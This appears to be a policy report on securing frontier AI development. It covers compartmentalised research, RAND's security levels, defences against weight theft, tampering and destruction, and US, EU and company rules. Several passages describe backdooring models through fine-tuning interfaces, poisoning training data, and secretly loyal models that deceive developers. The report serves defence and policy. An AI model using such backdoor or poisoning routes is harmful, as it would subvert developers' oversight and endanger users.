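The largest improvement in this example comes at ISL2, which also requires few resources. Dr Chen never needed the recipe, and once the company stops giving it to her, an intruder can't steal it from her account. But ISL2 relies on managers' judgement. An intruder who took over her manager's account might be able to talk the other team's leader into sending more.

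ISL3 replaces that judgement with formal rules and software. Each compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. Here, the training recipe is ALPINE and Dr Chen's data work is SUMMIT. The company keeps a list of who may enter each compartment, and its login system enforces the list. At ISL4, ALPINE and SUMMIT use separate encryption keys, so even someone with full control of every SUMMIT server can't read ALPINE's files. At ISL5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE.

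The summary is safer to share than the recipe, but Dr Chen can't check it. If its author misunderstands her question or leaves out an important exception, she may spend months collecting the wrong data.

### What one insider could take

In an example invented for this report, a company divides a training project among four teams of 25 people. Each team sees all of its own work but gets only summaries from the others.

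| Team | What a recruited member could take | What the thief would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | The network's architecture | The data filters and training settings |
| Data | The filters and the mix of sources | The architecture and training settings |
| Training | The settings and the code that runs the machines | The reasons behind the design and the data mix |
| Post-training | The fine-tuning methods and reward systems | A way to build the base model |

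Suppose each of the 100 people has an independent 1% chance a year of passing secrets to a spy. If everyone can see everything, there is a 63% chance that the whole project leaks within a year. If the project is divided among teams, the chance that something leaks is still 63%, but a thief needs a source in every team to get the whole project, and the chance of that is about one in 400.

Those odds hold only if nobody works across the teams. If three research leads need to see everything, the chance of losing the whole project rises more than tenfold, to about 3%. That is why RAND's ISL5 bans people from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The risks also aren't independent, because a spy agency can use its first recruit to identify the next.

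A single part can be valuable too, especially the post-training methods, which a thief could use without the other three teams' secrets. A company therefore has to consider each part's value when deciding how to divide its secrets. RAND suggests several divisions, such as separating general methods from those specific to dangerous capabilities, but leaves the choice to the company.

### Which research the division slows

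Keeping researchers from seeing one another's methods should do little harm to self-contained tasks, such as making one piece of code run faster, and will most harm work that combines several teams' results. Gundlach and colleagues found that training improvements can overlap, so their combined gain is much smaller than the separate results imply. Researchers who can't see one another's methods will find it harder to predict such overlaps and may discover them only after wasting large experiments.

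Restricting access also makes faults harder to find. A sudden jump in the loss can come from the data, the code, the hardware or sabotage, and an engineer who can examine only one of these may not be able to find the cause. Teams may also repeat one another's failed experiments, because a list of ideas that didn't work is also worth keeping secret.

Writing summaries also takes time. If the four teams exchange 30 a week, and each takes two hours to write and one to check, the company spends 90 hours a week on them. That is more than two full-time jobs, which is manageable for a project with 100 people. The company could lose much more through delays and missed opportunities. Dr Chen can ask about the recipe only because she knows it exists. Under strict secrecy, she might never learn that another team had solved her problem.

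### OpenAI's tents

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI compartmentalizes projects under a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project can see its code and data. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that during work on the o1 reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry, team members could discuss it only with colleagues who had access. Because people without access shared the offices, some conversations had to move elsewhere, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

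The company also introduced fingerprint scans for some areas, kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never go online, and blocked other internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval. It had been strengthening its security since 2024 but moved faster after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

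The changes made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, according to SiliconANGLE. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". Maginative reports that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. OpenAI later began giving people access to only what they needed, which is closer to RAND's approach.

These four articles are useful evidence that secrecy hinders research, but none gives a figure for the research time OpenAI lost. All four draw on the same Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed sources.

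OpenAI's reported measures correspond to several of RAND's levels. Tenting resembles measures at ISL2 or ISL3, while RAND reserves biometric checks and isolated networks for ISL4. These measures alone don't show that OpenAI meets ISL4, because the levels are cumulative and the articles don't mention most of the other requirements.

OpenAI also has an insider-risk team, which is supposed to stop staff from leaking its technology. In *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, Zafar relays a report by The Information that the company dismissed some of the team's members. OpenAI confirmed the changes, but a reorganisation might explain them, so they don't show that protection got weaker.

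Restricting access to o1's training method, known as tenting, may have kept the method secret, but it couldn't hide what the finished model did, and DeepSeek soon released a comparable one. A company that restricts access to a method for a year may gain much less than a year's advantage.

### What RAND's experts disputed

RAND's experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. They also agreed that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartments.

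Intelligence and cybersecurity specialists disagreed about physical security measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Each group may be right about a different kind of secret. Soundproofing makes sense for a short idea that researchers discuss aloud, but it does little to protect a pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code.

Some physical measures are also cheap enough to adopt without the rest of their security level. RAND places privacy filters for screens at ISL4, but testers in the Ponemon Institute's experiment easily read sensitive information in ordinary offices. A developer worried about visitors could buy filters long before it needed shielded rooms.

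Measures that would reduce productivity were also highly controversial. Experts on both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worthwhile for a particular company. More technical evidence about attacks won't settle that, because the answer depends on how much the company's methods are worth and how much research the measures would delay.

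To decide whether strict secrecy is worthwhile, a company would have to estimate how much it slows research, how large a lead it protects, and how much it reduces the chance of theft. Suppose secrecy slows the company's research by 10%, so it loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If its methods are nine months ahead and a theft would wipe out the whole lead, secrecy is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 13 percentage points. With a four-month lead, the cut would have to exceed 30 points. This calculation leaves out the harm a theft could do to other people, which might justify stronger protection than the company would choose for itself.

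RAND's panel had only one AI research specialist, so the people who would have to work under these restrictions had little say in the ratings. RAND later asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, for comments, and this may have helped.

### The case for publishing

RAND takes no position on which insights a company should keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights deserve protection and others could do more good if made public, and they call the wider question "highly contested".

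Today's secretive developers have benefited greatly from open research. Most build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Publication also lets others find mistakes. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published rules for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Two years later, DeepMind researchers corrected them with the Chinchilla result. If OpenAI had kept its rules private, outsiders couldn't have checked them, and OpenAI might have gone on wasting computing power.

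Safety research benefits in the same way. Graf and colleagues could measure how much poisoned text gets through Olmo 3's filters because the Allen Institute for AI had published the filters. Commercial developers' filters may be better or worse, but outsiders can't run the same test on them.

The best argument for secrecy is that publication is irreversible. A developer that withholds a method can still release it next year if it proves harmless, but it can't take back a published method that turns out to help people build weapons. This argument is strongest for cheap post-training methods, which even a small team could misuse, and weaker for a general efficiency gain that rivals will probably find within months, especially if keeping it secret slows the developer's own staff.

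Some methods are both safe and dangerous, so sorting them into those two groups doesn't resolve the conflict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more useful and helps developers train them to refuse harmful requests. If its inventors had kept it secret, they would have denied competitors both a commercial advantage and an important safety tool.

A developer could show its methods to a few outside reviewers under strict conditions instead of publishing them in full. But an auditor looking for hidden behaviour would want to examine the training data, reward systems and checkpoints together. If these belong to different top-level compartments, not even the company's own employees could have that access under ISL5. RAND says the level's strict constraints allow no exceptions.

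## Which theft defences carry over and what rules require

Like compartments, some other defences against theft have side effects. Some of the measures in RAND's weight benchmarks work against several threats, while others work only against copying or make a lost model harder to recover.

### Eight measures against four threats

RAND has not rated these measures against tampering or destruction, so the ratings below are the author's.

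| Measure | Copying weights | Tampering | Destruction | Stealing insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong: a full copy takes years | None: the attack comes in | None: the command comes in | Weak: a memo takes seconds |
| Fewer copies | Strong: fewer places to break into | Some: fewer files to check | Harmful: less to restore from | Some: fewer stray documents |
| Restricted interfaces to weights | Strong: users never read the files | Weak: some interfaces let users retrain the model | Some: ordinary users can't delete files | Weak: most methods are kept elsewhere |
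| Approval by several people | Strong: nobody can make a copy alone | Strong, if it covers data, code and releases | Strong, if it covers deletion | Some: it can't cover conversations |
| Confidential computing | Strong: weights stay encrypted in memory | Some: it can prove which code is running | None: an intruder can delete encrypted files | Some: it can hide code while it runs |
| Insider programme | Some: colleagues may notice warning signs | Some, if it includes data staff | Some: it may catch a grievance early | Some: it can't erase anyone's memory |
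| Supply-chain checks | Some: fewer ways in | Some: they catch altered software better than poisoned data | Some: fewer ways in for a wiper | Some: suppliers may hold secrets |
| Penetration testing | Strong: testers try to take the weights | Depends on whether testers try it | Depends on whether testers try it | Depends on whether testers try it |

Limits on outgoing data are the most specialised of these defences. For WSL4, RAND suggests hardware that caps total output at perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 3 kB a second, so a full copy would take 20 years.

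RAND warns that a copy with only 4 bits per weight may still work well, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a thief would need only 125 GB, which would take 15 months. RAND therefore advises developers to set the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

### Interfaces that accept changes

Restricted interfaces stop people from reading the weights, but researchers still need to train the model. RAND describes a fine-tuning interface that accepts gradients (the numbers used to adjust a model during training) and never reveals the weights. A dishonest researcher could use it to train a backdoor into the model without copying the weights.

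Another of RAND's options lets approved researchers upload any code to the server that holds the weights, but limits output to 400 kB an hour. This is a sensible way to let people experiment on a model they can't steal. However, the uploaded code could alter or delete the stored weights unless the developer also makes them read-only. RAND would give up to 100 people this kind of access, but let only 20 copy the weights. A developer worried about tampering needs a separate count of the people who can change the weights.

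Confidential computing has a similar limitation. It runs a program in a sealed part of the chip that even the machine's administrator can't inspect. RAND wants the chip to run only code that the developer has audited and signed, which makes it harder to tamper with a running model. But the chip will protect a model that learned a backdoor in training just as well as a clean one. If the only key to the weights is inside the chip, wrecking the chip also destroys that copy of the weights.

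### Approval, checks and delays

Approval by several people carries over best, because the developer can require it for any action. RAND applies it to copying the weights and to changes in security code. IAPS would extend it to edits to training data, updates to data filters and the release of new models. Neither list includes deleting checkpoints, which would be easy to add.

At WSL4, RAND also suggests waiting at least 24 hours before a change to the code that guards the weights takes effect, so that several people have a chance to block it. The same delay would be useful for deletion. In the Beijing case, staff noticed the missing files within 17 hours, and with a 24-hour delay they could have cancelled the command before it removed anything.

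RAND points out that one of its measures would help against tampering. From WSL3, the developer keeps a "gold image", a read-only, hashed copy of all the software that protects the weights, and frequently compares the software in use with it. RAND says developers could extend this check to the whole system's integrity. The check could then cover the training libraries, graders and data filters, though each approved update would need a new reference copy.

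Insider programmes carry over less well. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Those cases involved taking data, so they don't show how often people notice a saboteur. RAND's strictest screening at WSL4 is also for people with direct access to the weights, which an employee who selects training data may not have.

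Supply-chain checks have gaps that matter more for tampering than for theft. At WSL4, RAND requires software that meets level 3 of SLSA, a standard for recording how a program was built. RAND notes that SLSA doesn't rule out altered source code or a supplier who deliberately adds malicious code. SLSA also doesn't cover the other packages a program relies on, and RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review. None of these checks covers the data a developer buys. IAPS wants more research into how data suppliers could prove that nobody has altered their products.

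### Testing for more than theft

A penetration test covers only the attacks the testers try. At WSL4, RAND calls for software inside the protected area that continually tries to copy itself out, and a team that looks for ways to remove the weights by hand. A developer could pass both tests and still be unable to stop an intruder from replacing its model or deleting every backup.

IAPS proposes government-led exercises with two kinds of team. Intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems, while specialist companies would assume a break-in had succeeded and try to corrupt a model. IAPS suggests splitting the work because few people are good at both. The companies would start with full access and full knowledge of the defences, then repeat the exercise with less of each to find out how much protection the developer needs.

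The test would use a replica of the training system, since attacking the real one could ruin a run worth millions of dollars. This makes the test less realistic. IAPS also doesn't know how to test pre-training poisoning, because the planted behaviour has to survive all the later training before anyone can tell whether the attack worked.

The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a team from the US National Security Agency simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using publicly available tools. The exercise showed that the defences were inadequate, and IAPS credits it with helping lead to what became US Cyber Command.

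Developers can run cheaper tests themselves. IAPS suggests putting known poisoned samples into the incoming data to see whether the filters catch them. Developers could also ask staff to try loading an unsigned checkpoint, or have testers count how many backups one stolen account could delete.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, imposes its main security duty on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (text reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The duty therefore covers tampering with weights as well as theft.

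It sets no minimum standard of protection, though. Each developer describes its own practices and then has to follow them, so a developer that promised very little could comply easily. If a developer promised to check every checkpoint's signature, it would break the law by stopping those checks.

The wording also leaves it unclear whether some attacks are covered. Poisoned web text changes the weights through training that the developer authorised, so it may not count as unauthorized modification. Deleting or encrypting the weights might count, but the provision doesn't mention either. It also doesn't cover training methods. The act defines "deploy" but not "unreleased", which could describe any weights the developer hasn't published or only those it hasn't yet put into service. Under the narrower meaning, the provision wouldn't cover replacing a model that was already in service.

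The duty to report incidents is narrower still. According to the text in AGORA, developers must report unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, only if it results in death or injury. A developer that found a backdoor before anyone was hurt wouldn't have to report it on that ground. It might have to report a secretly loyal model under a separate heading for models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

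New York's amended RAISE Act now uses California's language about modification and transfer of unreleased weights, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

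The amendment narrowed the RAISE Act's reporting duty. Under the earlier version, described in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a developer might have had to report unauthorised access to weights, or a critical failure of the controls on changing a model, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The amended act, like California's, requires developers to report these events only if they result in death or injury, so the state may never learn of tampering that a developer catches in time. New York's deadline of 72 hours is shorter than California's, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

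### The EU code and company policies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that follow its safety and security chapter specify which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. The chapter also lists measures that resemble RAND's, such as a register of every place that stores weights, output limits on interfaces, and confidential computing.

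The code also recommends checking training data for signs of tampering, as a defence against sabotage. It is therefore broader than the American laws, which refer only to weights. But it doesn't specify how thorough the checks should be, so a company could satisfy the wording with a filter that catches only crudely poisoned data.

Company policies have concentrated on theft. They change often, so any comparison holds only for particular versions. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard to make weights harder to steal, with measures that included limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security as models reach its "High" and "Critical" thresholds, but those thresholds measure what a model can do. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level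 for each dangerous capability, so outsiders can judge the company against a published scale.

| Rule or policy | Theft of weights | Tampering | Destruction | Theft of insights | Measurable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered | Covered for weights | Unclear | Not covered | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Covered | Covered for weights | Unclear | Not covered | None |
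| EU code, 2025 | Covered | Covered, including training data | No separate goal | No separate goal | Company chooses which attackers to stop |
| Anthropic, ASL-3, 2025 | Main aim | No separate goal | No separate goal | No separate goal | Anthropic's own standard |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Main aim | No separate goal | No separate goal | No separate goal | OpenAI's own standard |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Main aim | No separate goal | No separate goal | No separate goal | RAND's levels for theft |

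A company can still protect itself against threats that its policy doesn't mention. Access controls and supply-chain checks help against tampering, whatever the company's reason for adopting them. But outsiders have no agreed way to judge how good that protection is.

### Does integrity need its own levels?

Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, who wrote the IAPS study, argue that AI integrity has no framework like RAND's for theft, which maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete guidance. Banerjee adds that developers may be moving so fast that they skip even easy checks, such as comparing a checkpoint's loss with the log. A published standard would at least make such omissions visible.

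IAPS proposes three integrity levels based on RAND's three strongest attacker classes, the weakest of which covers criminal gangs and insiders. NIST would write the levels as voluntary standards, starting with the lowest. The current outline covers topics such as data provenance and checks on deployed weights, but it doesn't assign specific measures to each level, so developers can't yet use it to rate themselves.

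RAND's attacker classes may also be a poor fit for tampering. They rank attackers by resources, which makes sense for a break-in, but one amateur can try to poison public data for almost nothing. IAPS itself expects terrorist groups with small budgets to choose this route, and doubts that financially motivated criminals would tamper at all. A scale that begins with professional gangs would leave out some of the people most likely to try, so it needs a lower level for developers that only want to stop outsiders from planting text.

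Security engineers have graded integrity in other fields for decades. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba of the American research organisation MITRE proposed a system in which every program and file has an integrity level, and no program may read data from a lower level than its own. Any developer that trains a trusted model on web text breaks this rule, which helps explain why existing schemes don't transfer easily to AI. SLSA's levels are a closer model because they grade how well a supplier can prove where software came from. A similar scale for AI could start with signed checkpoints and end with training runs that outsiders can repeat.

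The higher levels might be very expensive. IAPS considers saving the weights, optimizer state and data at every training step, but acknowledges that storage would be a problem. If each checkpoint takes 14 TB and a run has 100,000 steps, the full record would take 1.4 million TB. Saving only 100 checkpoints would take 1,400 TB, but an auditor would know much less about what happened between them.

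Banerjee also suggests running all the training data through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. This might reveal both the trigger and the backdoor, but only if the poisoned examples are still in the data, so the developer needs storage that an insider can't alter. Processing text once takes roughly a third of the computing needed to train on it, so checking the $216 million run from the earlier example might cost $72 million, plus the cost of generating answers. Checking only the post-training data would cost far less.

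### The case for a narrow list

Keeping an inventory narrow makes sense because it makes the entries easier to compare. RAND's experts could compare very different techniques by asking whether each would help an attacker steal the weights. Tampering has no single measure of success. Giving a model a slight political bias and giving it a secret loyalty are both successful attacks, but an attacker who can do one may be far from able to do the other.

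A longer list would also need many more judgements. RAND gave 190 scores, one for each of 38 vectors and five attacker classes. Scoring the same vectors for all four aims would take 760, and adding techniques such as data poisoning would take more. Most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so a list four times as long might rest on very few opinions. There are also far fewer public cases of tampering with AI models to check those opinions against.

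Security teams have limited time as well. For WSL3, RAND suggests a team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger. At a company with 1,000 employees, that is 50 people. If the company moved ten of them to integrity work without replacing them, the team working on theft would shrink by a fifth. Some of the integrity work would also help prevent theft, but the company might still fall short of a security level it had publicly promised to meet.

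A developer that ignores tampering, destruction and theft of research insights remains exposed to them, and following a theft benchmark closely might even leave it worse off. At WSL5, RAND puts security so far ahead of availability that it forbids staff to connect outside equipment to an isolated network during an emergency. That may be right for the most dangerous models, but a company should know how much availability it is giving up.

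### One list or several?

Separate inventories would repeat a lot of material, since stolen passwords, bribed staff and compromised suppliers can lead to all four kinds of attack. They could also contain conflicting advice, such as deleting spare checkpoints to prevent theft but keeping them for recovery. IAPS wants integrity protections built into existing standards partly to avoid competing frameworks.

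A single security level for everything would be worse, because it would hide those conflicts. One developer might have excellent theft protection but no offline backups, while another has excellent offline backups but little theft protection. A combined score might put them at the same level, though they are exposed to different attacks.

The best arrangement is probably one list of attack routes and defences, with separate ratings for each aim. Similarly, the US government's FIPS 199 standard has since 2004 required agencies to rate the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, as low, moderate or high. These ratings describe how much protection a system needs rather than how much it has, but they show that a common scheme can rate all three separately.

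RAND's benchmark for WSL3 refers to NIST SP 800-171, which focuses on keeping government information confidential. Its benchmark for WSL4 adds FedRAMP High, a set of requirements for cloud services that also covers integrity and availability. A developer that meets WSL4 should therefore have some protection against tampering and destruction, although FedRAMP wasn't designed to find backdoors in neural networks.

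Experts could score the 760 combinations in stages, starting with insiders who can change training data or delete checkpoints, because the evidence there is better and the defences are relatively cheap. They should then rate outsiders who poison public data separately, because stronger network security does little to stop them.

New standards could take effect in California without a new law. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, according to the text in AGORA. If NIST published integrity levels, those developers would have to explain their approach to them, and the state could enforce any level they promised to meet.
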